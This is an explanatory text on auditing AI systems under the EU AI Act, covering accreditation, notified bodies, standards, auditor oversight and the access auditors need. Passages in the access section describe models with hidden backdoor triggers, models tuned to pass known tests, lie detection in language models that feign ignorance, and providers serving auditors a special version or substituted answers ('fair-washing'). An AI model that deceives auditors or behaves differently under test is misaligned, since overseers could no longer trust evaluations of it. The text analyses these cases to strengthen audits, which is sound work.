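An auditor with no ties to the provider of a CV-screening tool may still lack the skill to audit it. An authority that wants to assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, therefore also needs a way to decide which ones are competent. EU product law splits this decision between several public bodies. The first stage is accreditation, where a body with public authority formally recognises that an auditing or testing organisation is competent and impartial. Accreditation alone does not entitle an organisation to certify products under the AI Act.

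### From accreditation to the Commission's list

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body. The Dutch one is the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), and the Netherlands is a useful example because two large certification companies have already started on the route there. A company that wants to certify face-recognition systems goes through five steps:

1. The accreditation body examines the company's procedures, records and staff files, and normally watches it at work.
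2. A notifying authority checks the company against the AI Act's conditions and designates it. The Dutch government's *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, a draft bill, gives this task to the economy minister for most biometric systems.
3. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. They have two weeks if the company has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.
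4. The Commission gives the new notified body a number and adds it to a public list, as Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires.
5. The accreditation body and the notifying authority monitor the company, and either can suspend or withdraw its own approval.

The first step is optional under the Act, though a company that skips it must prove its competence with other documents. Countries may also let their accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring for the notifying authority, so the first two steps can largely merge. In Germany, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the authorities that already handle notified bodies under each product law were to take on the AI work, unless lawmakers decided otherwise.

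In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the RvA had accredited it for three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. BSI (2026), a British competitor, announced the same accreditation two weeks later. DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. This was premature, because accreditation is only the first step and neither company announced a designation.

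BSI called its accreditation temporary, and the RvA's *Policy rule Accreditations* (2025) explains why temporary accreditation exists. A company cannot show that it assesses AI systems well until it has assessed some, but it may not assess any under the Act until the state designates it. The RvA can therefore grant a temporary accreditation after checking everything except how the company carries out assessments. Once the company has its designation, RvA staff watch its first assessment and examine the file. If they have not finished within a year of the designation, the accreditation lapses.

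A temporary accreditation is valid for one year. If the RvA applies that limit strictly, BSI's accreditation will end in March 2027, nine months before the rules for biometric systems take effect. BSI would need a designation by then, and soon afterwards it would need a customer whose assessment the RvA could watch. Few providers have a reason to buy a compulsory certificate that early, although some may want to avoid a queue. DEKRA did not say whether its accreditation was also temporary, but it faced the same obstacle.

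Full accreditation runs in four-year cycles. The RvA normally assesses a company every year, visits its main office at least every two years and looks at a sample of its work each time. A company usually loses its accreditation for any activity it has not carried out for two years. This rule makes sense for laboratories, but it could cause AI assessors to lose their accreditation during a quiet period, leaving too few when demand returns.

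The RvA can suspend a company for reasons including fraud, misleading the RvA's assessors and failing to correct a serious fault. A suspension lasts up to six months, or a year in exceptional cases. During that time, the company may not issue new accredited certificates, but a certification body must keep supervising the ones it has already issued. The RvA publishes the suspension and informs the authority that designated the company. That authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can step in if the member state fails to act. Under the Dutch bill, the minister could also fine a notified body that neglects its duties.

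### What the standards cover

The word "accredited" means little unless one knows what work the accreditation covers. Most of the relevant standards come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and each applies to a different kind of work.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Competence to judge a particular product against requirements | Certifying a face-recognition system |
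| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Competence to judge how a company organises its work | Certifying a software company's quality management |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competence to produce valid measurements | Measuring how often the system matches the wrong person |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop or use AI | Policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI | The CV tool's provider |
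| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | AI-specific additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The firm that audits the CV tool's provider |

Unlike the other standards, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the company that an auditor examines. A provider can be certified under it, and the firm that issues the certificate should be accredited under 17021-1 and 42006. American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited BSI to certify companies to 42001, and BSI lists these accreditations separately from its accreditation for biometric systems.

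A testing laboratory has a narrower job than a certifier. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French accreditation body has accredited CLR Labs under ISO/IEC 17025 to evaluate biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. Such a laboratory can establish that a face-recognition system wrongly matches one person in a thousand, but a certifier decides whether that rate is acceptable for a particular use.

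The AI Act does not specify which standard a notified body should meet. The association of European accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for assessments of biometric systems, because the assessor has to examine the system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body but write in their own name, agree in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They point out that a firm accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has no recognised competence to assess a technical system. For some products, such as certain radio equipment, the association recommends 17021-1, with the added requirement that auditors know the product.

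All these accreditations belong to organisations, so an accredited firm might still send a novice to examine the CV tool. The Act requires notified bodies to have legal personality, so an excellent machine-learning specialist working alone could not become one. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, covers bodies that certify individuals. The RvA checks only a sample of staff files. If a firm's three AI specialists left for better-paid jobs at a developer, its accreditation could continue until the firm reported the change or the RvA discovered it at the next annual assessment.

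### Why a certified company can sell a faulty product

A certificate for a management system is evidence about how a company works. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking CVs may have a written procedure to test every new version for bias against women and have a manager approve the result. An auditor finds test reports and signatures for each version and issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The tool may still rank women lower, because the procedure tolerates a large gap between men's and women's rankings or uses test CVs from only one occupation. If the company sells several products, the auditor may have sampled records from a different product.

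The PIP breast implants are an extreme case. TÜV Rheinland was responsible for auditing the manufacturer's quality system, but PIP still filled the implants with the wrong silicone.

Jacobs and colleagues want an assessor to examine both the product and the company that makes it. They argue that a single inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or its inner workings are opaque, since much then depends on how the company deals with unexpected behaviour. They criticised the Commission's 2025 proposal, which would have allowed some products with AI components to reach the market after a check of quality management alone. The law that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 requires checks of both the product and quality management when a notified body assesses these products.

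The provider of a CV tool could pay an accredited certifier for a voluntary assessment of the tool against the AI Act. But under the RvA's rules, the certifier could not declare under its accreditation that the tool complies with the law. It could only declare that there is justified confidence that the tool complies, and it would have to list what it had examined. An employer reading the provider's website may well miss the difference.

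### What a notified body has to be

Article 31 of the AI Act sets the conditions for designating a notified body, several of which concern independence. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its managers and its assessors may not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independent judgement. However, the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. These conditions still allow the provider to choose and pay the body.

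The conditions on competence are fairly general. The body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of data, the Act's requirements and the relevant types of AI. It may use subcontractors, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. It must also protect confidential information, carry liability insurance, meet suitable cybersecurity requirements and keep up with new standards. The article does not set a minimum number of specialists or a test they must pass, so how demanding the conditions are depends largely on how strictly each country's authority reads them.

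The 2026 amendments require the authority to define a body's competence more narrowly, using the codes in the new Annex XIV. One set of codes identifies the use or the product law, and another identifies the technology.

| System | Code for the use or product law | A likely technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a distance | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |
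| Infusion pump software | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0201, structured data |
| CV-screening tool | None | AIH 0203, text, or AIH 0301, generative AI |

A body might therefore be competent to assess medical devices that analyse measurements but not those built on a language model. A technology code would fit the CV tool, but technology codes can be used only with a code of the other kind. The code for "other emerging AI technologies", which includes AI agents, seems far too broad to show that a body understands any one of them.

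The amendments also simplify applications. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the product law has such a procedure. A body already designated under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and the designation holds for all of them. It may reuse documents from its earlier designations.

Notified bodies for products such as medical devices also received temporary powers to assess AI. The notifying authority must already have checked them against four of Article 31's conditions: independence from the provider, no involvement in AI development, professional competence, and enough expert staff. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

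The law is less clear about what happens to a body whose application is still pending on that date. Its introduction describes the temporary powers as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end them in January 2028, but the binding article sets only a deadline for applying. The AI requirements for medical devices take effect in August 2028. If the 18-month limit applies, the body assessing an infusion pump could therefore lose its powers six months before the manufacturer has to comply.

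### How many assessors there are

The two accreditations announced in March 2026 suggest that there were very few assessors for biometric systems, and neither company was on the Commission's list at that point. Designation also requires a notifying authority, which several member states still lacked in June.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designations under the AI Act to begin only in early 2027. That would leave about 18 months for bodies to be designated and to assess the first devices. The association complained that governments had let almost two years pass largely unused, and predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline. Its members would benefit from an easier designation procedure, but they also have experience of being designated under the rules for medical devices.

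The 2017 Medical Device Regulation required every notified body in the field to apply for a new designation. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first body received its designation in January 2019. By January 2023 there were 36, according to the European Commission. Manufacturers had applied for 8,120 certificates and received 1,990, while nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. The notified bodies estimated that they could issue about 7,000 new ones by then.

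The EU responded by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Slow assessors were part of the problem, but many manufacturers also had not yet applied. There were about 50 notified bodies by 2025.

If there are too few assessors to check compliance, lawmakers may postpone the rules, as the EU has already done once with the AI Act. But a shortage could also have a good effect, because a notified body with a two-year queue has less reason to please any particular client.

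Outside checks of CV tools would need many more people. If there were 1,000 tools on the EU market, each needing 30 working days of auditing a year, and each auditor worked 200 days a year, the task would occupy 150 full-time auditors. These figures are invented, but a shortage on that scale could probably be overcome, since the AI Office alone has about that many staff. Training the auditors and accrediting their firms would still take time. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, granted accreditations to 19 new customers across all fields in 2025, according to its *Optimization of our services*, and to 13 in 2024. Those figures exclude existing customers that add AI to their accreditation.

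### Whether accreditation has to wait for the standards

A common objection is that nobody can certify an auditor as competent until the audit criteria are settled. An accreditation body can check that a laboratory measures lead in water correctly because chemists agree on the right answer. There is no such agreement on how accurate a face-recognition system must be, or how large a gap between men and women a CV tool may show.

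The state of the harmonised standards partly supports the objection. CEN and CENELEC approved the first one, EN 18286, in June 2026. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. An auditor can therefore check a provider's procedures against an agreed text. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which would help an auditor judge the system itself, are still unfinished.

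The RvA nevertheless accredited DEKRA and BSI three months before CEN and CENELEC had approved even EN 18286. The RvA's own rules require a company to show that its methods are valid and its results reliable. A company assessing a biometric system can show this for some of the work, such as measuring error rates on a known set of faces. It is hard to see how it could show this for the final judgement that the system is accurate enough.

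Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's requirements for assessors appear well suited to their task. They argue convincingly that the accreditation standards cover the right kinds of technical and organisational competence, but they do not show that two accredited bodies would reach the same verdict on the same system. If verdicts differed, a provider could choose the more lenient body, even though both were validly accredited.

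The law makes a notified body compulsory for biometric systems when the standards are missing, so waiting for the standards would not solve this problem. The notified body will have to judge these systems without an agreed threshold. Accreditation can at least establish that the body can measure, knows the technology and gives reasons for its conclusions.

Auditors can also be tested without settling every threshold. Laboratories regularly take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results. The RvA considers these results when it renews an accreditation. An organiser could do the same for AI by giving each audit firm a copy of the same CV tool with ten deliberate faults.

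The test would need more than ten faults to be fair. Suppose the pass mark is nine out of ten and a firm's chance of finding each fault is independent of the others. A weak firm with a 60 per cent chance of finding each fault would pass about 5 per cent of the time, and a strong firm with a 90 per cent chance would still fail about 26 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with different faults would distinguish weak firms from strong ones more reliably, and would stop firms from learning what to look for.

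The objection is therefore a good reason to keep early accreditations narrow and temporary. An early approval need not become permanent, because the RvA can make a company apply for an extension of its accreditation when a new standard requires new skills.

### Inspecting the auditors' finished work

American accounting has a stronger system for overseeing auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom that their auditors had not stopped. Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The board sets auditing standards, inspects finished audits, and can fine or ban firms and individual accountants. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and securities brokers funds the board.

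In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. But all these firms had registered, and licensed accountants had signed the opinions, so checking who may enter the profession evidently does not ensure that auditors do each job properly.

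Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, and in 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might fail. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the two results are consistent.

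An accreditation body already does part of this work by watching assessments and reading files. It can punish an auditor by suspending or withdrawing its accreditation, which is a drastic step against a firm that many manufacturers depend on, but it does not issue fines. The notifying authority could fill this gap if it had fining powers like those in the Dutch bill and staff able to repeat an AI audit. Those staff would be hard to find, but inspecting a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing them all.

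A public overseer is itself vulnerable to leaks and political opposition. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the accounting board planned to inspect, partly through former board employees whom the firm had hired. They used the lists to improve the files before the inspectors came, and KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. An overseer of AI auditors would recruit from an even smaller pool, so it would need to keep secret which audits it will inspect from the industry its staff might later join. It would also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the securities regulator, though the proposal failed in the Senate.

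Britain has started with the people who do the work. In 2024 the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, its term for services that measure and evaluate AI systems, and 84 of them specialised in it. Buyers had little way to tell which firms were good. In September 2025 the government published a plan to professionalise the field. It saw certification or registration of individual practitioners as a likely goal but thought the field too young for a formal scheme. Instead, it would bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills practitioners need, and guidance on the information they should be able to see. It also set aside £11 million for research into new methods.

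The British approach can work without finished product standards, because a skills test can cover statistics, software and interviewing before anyone has agreed on an acceptable error rate. But it is voluntary, so the weakest firms can ignore it. Unlike accreditation of a firm, a personal certificate would move with the auditor from one employer to the next. An auditor who lost the certificate for approving a CV tool without testing it would still be without it after changing employers.

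## Access: what the auditor must be allowed to see and test

A competent, independent auditor can still miss a fault if the provider shows it too little. An auditor of the CV-screening tool might get only the login that employers use, or it might get the model, the training data and a week with the engineers. How much access it needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

### Kinds of access

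| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | It sends inputs and sees outputs | Does a different name on the same CV change the ranking? |
| Output probabilities | It also sees the scores behind each output | Does a woman's name lower the score even when the decision stays the same? |
| White-box | It can inspect the model's internals, and sometimes change them | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details? |
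| Training data | It sees the examples the model learned from | Did the tool learn from past hiring decisions that favoured men? |
| Documents and logs | It sees design records, test reports and records of use | What did the provider test, and how has the tool treated real applicants? |
| Staff interviews | It can question the people who built and approved the tool | Did an engineer raise a concern before release, and what happened next? |

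A model's internals include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Specialists call access to output probabilities "grey-box" because the probabilities reveal a little about these internals.

The provider cannot always grant access to everything in the table. Employers hold many of the logs on real applicants, for example, so an auditor hired by the provider may need the employers' agreement too. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, but engineers may misremember or speak carefully in front of a manager, so the auditor has to compare their answers with the documents.

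### Whether testing from outside is enough

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and see its outputs but could not examine its internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than this. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when it receives a particular input. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And if a filter blocks harmful answers, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself would be safe without it.

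With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, and so search for failures systematically. The auditor can also train the model slightly further to see whether dangerous abilities reappear. Training data, code and documents, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, help the auditor trace a fault to its source. Three of the group's 21 researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access, but this doesn't affect the technical points.

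Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on what black-box tests can do and regard black-box access as the minimum for any auditor. A black-box test can show directly that a hiring tool ranks a CV lower under a woman's name, whereas a skewed training set may or may not have affected the tool's decisions. The same test also works on any provider's product, even after the provider retrains the model, and takes few resources to repeat.

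The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, and would often supplement them with other evidence. But they think auditors seldom need access to the entire development process, partly because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

### Measuring what deeper access adds

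Neither paper measured how much each additional kind of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did so experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in late November. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network they trained to carry out an audit task using only the information they gave it.

They varied three resources together:

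- Access: the probe saw only the system's output, then also the scores or probabilities behind it, then also its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data: the number of queries, or recorded answers, that the probe could use.
- Compute: the size of the probe.

The researchers trained and tested probes at each combination of the three, with 64 runs per combination to allow for chance. They then drew curves joining the combinations that gave equally good audits. If one curve included both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

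| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input as the answer to this one? | Is the language model's reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
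| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Effect of deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Score rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less with each further one |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
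| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies |

An error of 0.01 in the first task means the estimated gap was off by one percentage point. The score in the other two tasks is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

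Looking inside the system barely helped the auditor measure the fairness gap. The gap is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed, and the auditor is limited mainly by how many outputs it has.

For manipulated answers, a probe given only the final yes or no did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The simulated developer's substitute was a similar input that the system had classified the other way with about the same confidence. The first hidden layer was among the most useful, presumably because it still carried details of the input that later layers had lost.

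The lie-detection task used an existing collection of replies from a model that had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. With 3,000 replies, a probe scored 0.90 with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With only 100 replies, the probe with one hidden layer still scored 0.92.

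These averages hide large differences between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the lack of access to the hidden layers. A regulator that set an access rule after testing one model could therefore get it wrong for another.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.67 on these lies, down from 0.99. For two of the models, the score on one kind of lie fell to about the level of guessing. Training on more data often made the scores on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor rarely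 knows in advance how a model might lie, so the scores above 0.9 are a poor guide to how well the probes would work in practice.

The experiments have other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks used five made-up input features, while a CV tool reads pages of text. The researchers knew the right answers and needed them to train the probes. A better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments tested access only to outputs and hidden layers, so they don't show how useful training data, documents or interviews would be. Goyal and colleagues regard the method as a template for other audit tasks and expect the trade-offs to differ between them.

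### When more queries can replace deeper access

More queries are a good substitute for access to the model when the question concerns the system's typical behaviour and the auditor can see that behaviour in the outputs. One such question is whether the CV tool shortlists men more often than women. If the provider refuses to reveal the model, the auditor can reasonably ask to run more test queries instead.

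Queries are a poor substitute for fuller access when a fault depends on an input the auditor is unlikely to try, or when the answers may not come from the real system. They also cannot establish what the provider knew, where its data came from or whether it tests updates properly. Much of the AI Act concerns such matters, including risk management and data governance, so an auditor could not judge compliance with large parts of it even with unlimited queries.

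Sometimes an auditor has records of past decisions but cannot run new queries. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation that estimates how well each feature of an input predicts the system's decision. The researchers used it on a CV filter built on an OpenAI model to highlight the words that best predicted acceptance or rejection. The method needs no extra queries, while two standard methods typically need 500 and 5,000 to explain a single decision.

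A word that predicts rejection did not necessarily cause it. "Netball" might predict rejection because the tool penalises the word itself or something else that netball players' CVs have in common. The method is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for proving discrimination.

### How many cases an audit needs

Take a CV tool that shortlists 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many cases in each group:

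n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, so the auditor would wrongly report a difference in 5 per cent of audits of a tool that had none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the auditor would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.30 and 0.25, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 men and 1,250 women.

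The number of cases needed rises steeply as the gap between groups narrows. About 290 cases per group are enough to distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but distinguishing 30 from 28 takes about 8,100. To check whether the tool disadvantages women over fifty, the auditor needs that many women over fifty in the data, which is more than a small employer's records will contain.

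An audit that is too small will usually clear a biased tool. With 300 cases per group, the auditor would miss a gap between 30 and 25 per cent about 72 per cent of the time. An employer could learn very little from a finding of "no significant difference" unless the report included the sample size and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected.

Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of such a test to a legal presumption. If the auditor assumes that the tool is fair until the data show otherwise, a small sample favours the provider. If the auditor instead starts by assuming that the gap is unacceptably large, a small sample counts against the provider, which then has a reason to supply more data. Lawmakers who require a statistical audit should therefore decide which assumption applies.

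Query access can make the test much smaller, because the auditor can submit the same CV twice with only the name changed. Suppose the tool accepts the man's version and rejects the woman's in 6 per cent of pairs, and does the reverse in 1 per cent. The net difference is again five percentage points, but the auditor needs only about 220 pairs to detect it. This tests only the effect of the name, though. A tool that marked applicants down for career breaks would pass and could still shortlist fewer women, so the auditor should also examine results for real applicants.

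If a failure is so rare that the auditor sees none in testing, the auditor can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is f, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For other large numbers of trials, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

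A tool that reads a million CVs a year could still fail almost 1,000 times at a failure rate just below 0.1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 slight variations on one CV provide much less assurance. And if the tool fails only when a CV contains a hidden trigger phrase, 3,000 trials without the phrase will not detect the failure.

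### Who may demand access

| Who | What the AI Act entitles them to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body under Annex VII | Data sets, further tests and entry to development premises, and if necessary the trained model and its parameters | Only for systems it assesses, with no right to source code |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and data sets, and if necessary source code | Only what its task requires |
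| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents obtained through the market surveillance authority, and a right to ask it to organise tests | Only Annex III systems, and only within the body's own remit |
| Auditor hired voluntarily by the provider | Nothing | Depends on the contract |
| Researchers, journalists and campaign groups | Nothing | Depends on what the provider or its customers will show them |

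The Act gives a notified body examining a face-recognition system fairly strong rights. Annex VII, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, entitles the body to full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. The body may ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may also run more tests at later periodic audits. A provider that refuses to cooperate risks not getting its certificate.

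The notified body may examine the model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. This rule protects providers from unnecessary demands, but it works less well for hidden faults than for visible ones. A backdoor may leave no trace in the documents or ordinary tests, so a notified body could complete both without seeing any reason to examine the model.

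Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, notes that the Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see source code. She suggests that lawmakers removed this right because providers doubted that notified bodies would keep the code confidential. For a neural network, losing access to the code may matter less than it seems, because the code mainly describes how to train and run the model, and what the model has learned is stored in its parameters.

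Neither kind of access helps much if the provider doesn't have the model. Many CV tools run on a language model that belongs to another company. If a market surveillance authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about such a model, it may ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Annex VII does not give notified bodies a similar way to request this information.

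Bodies that enforce equality law could help job applicants, who have no right to test the tool themselves. If the documents are not enough to show whether the tool discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and must be closely involved in that test. Data protection law does give applicants a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions, but Söderlund points out that trade secrets can limit this right.

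A voluntary auditor's contract may grant it very little access, even in a serious case. According to Goyal and colleagues, outside investigators at OpenAI in August 2026 could not query the main model involved. An auditor in this position can refuse to give an opinion, but it cannot force the provider to open its files.

Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to give researchers access to at least high-risk AI systems, as the Digital Services Act does for platform data. They also want the Act's right of access extended to journalists and campaign groups. Researchers now rely on companies' goodwill, and some receive documents but no access to the system. A right limited to approved researchers and specific questions would be a reasonable start, and it would give authorities evidence about products that no notified body examines.

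### Secrets, personal data and theft

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a tool if its design leaked, and the training data for a CV tool may include thousands of people's employment histories. But Söderlund cites legal scholars who found that companies have also used secrecy to hide unrepresentative data and programming errors.

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no time limit, but it does not prevent disclosure to a public authority when the law requires this in the public interest. A provider therefore cannot cite trade secrecy to refuse a lawful demand under the AI Act. Söderlund sees the Act as an example of "qualified transparency", the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's term for giving trusted examiners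 full access and binding them to confidentiality.

Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality on authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Authorities may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article probably does not cover a voluntary auditor of the CV tool, so that auditor's duty would come from its contract. The contract should still allow the auditor to report breaches to the authority.

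Theft is a bigger worry for the most capable AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the dangers of different kinds of access to such models. It draws on three workshops and consultations with experts, including AI company staff. Its authors work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. Some of the ratings are below, with a dash where the paper gives none.

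| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues found that every kind of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to train a rough copy of the model on its answers.

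The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples do not involve auditors. In one close precedent, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. The matrix also does not separate the risk an auditor adds from the risk that already exists. For instance, it gives queries a high risk rating for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can send queries once a model is on sale. The matrix also leaves out the benefits of access, so a company can use it to choose precautions but not to decide whether to admit the auditor.

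Several precautions let auditors examine a model without taking a copy. An auditor can work in a secure room at the provider's premises, or remotely on a system that blocks copying. Casper and colleagues describe a form of remote access that lets the auditor run almost any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters. Hurel and colleagues add protected hardware, vetted staff, session logs, logins that expire automatically and a duty to destroy data afterwards.

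Supervised remote access would probably be enough for the CV tool, since Annex VII already envisages it for data sets and a recruitment model is a less attractive target for foreign spies. But if the provider's engineers can read the session logs during the audit, they can see which groups the auditor is comparing and adjust the tool. A separate security team or an outside host should therefore keep the logs until the auditor has finished.

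### Protection for good-faith testing

Researchers without a contract face legal as well as practical problems. EU trade secrets law treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to obtain information, but a company's terms of service may forbid automated testing or false accounts. Testing the CV tool with invented applicants could break both rules. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, and a university may not want to pay for the defence.

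A safe harbour protects testers from such action if they behave responsibly. Hurel and colleagues suggest including one in evaluators' contracts, along with a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. But a contract protects only the people who sign it. AlgorithmWatch, which gave up its Instagram study after Facebook objected, would have needed protection in law or a public promise from the company.

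A safe harbour for testers needs conditions, because anyone trying to steal a model could claim to be auditing it. A sensible rule might protect testers who collect no more personal data than they need, avoid disrupting the service, and give the company a short time to fix dangerous faults before they publish, but it should not let the company veto publication. Even a generous safe harbour would not give researchers access to a tool sold only to employers.

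### Systems that behave differently under audit

Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. An AI provider could similarly mislead an auditor by connecting the auditor's account to a special version of the tool, or by removing the worst cases from a sample of past decisions before handing it over. Researchers call this kind of manipulation "fair-washing", and the second experiment by Goyal and colleagues simulated a simple form of it.

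That experiment suggests that internals help an auditor detect substituted answers, but only if the internals are real. The simulated developer passed on the activations the system produced for the substitute input. A more determined developer could invent activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the model itself in an environment the provider cannot alter, but it still has to check that the model is the one customers use.

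The auditor can check whether customers get the audited version by using an employer's account, without telling the provider. If the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of CVs, sending 300 randomly chosen CVs to both gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch. Tools built on language models may give different answers for the same CV on different days, so the auditor first has to measure how much the answers normally vary. To repeat the check later, the auditor needs a copy of the audited version. If the AI Office supervises the tool, it can order the provider to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance.

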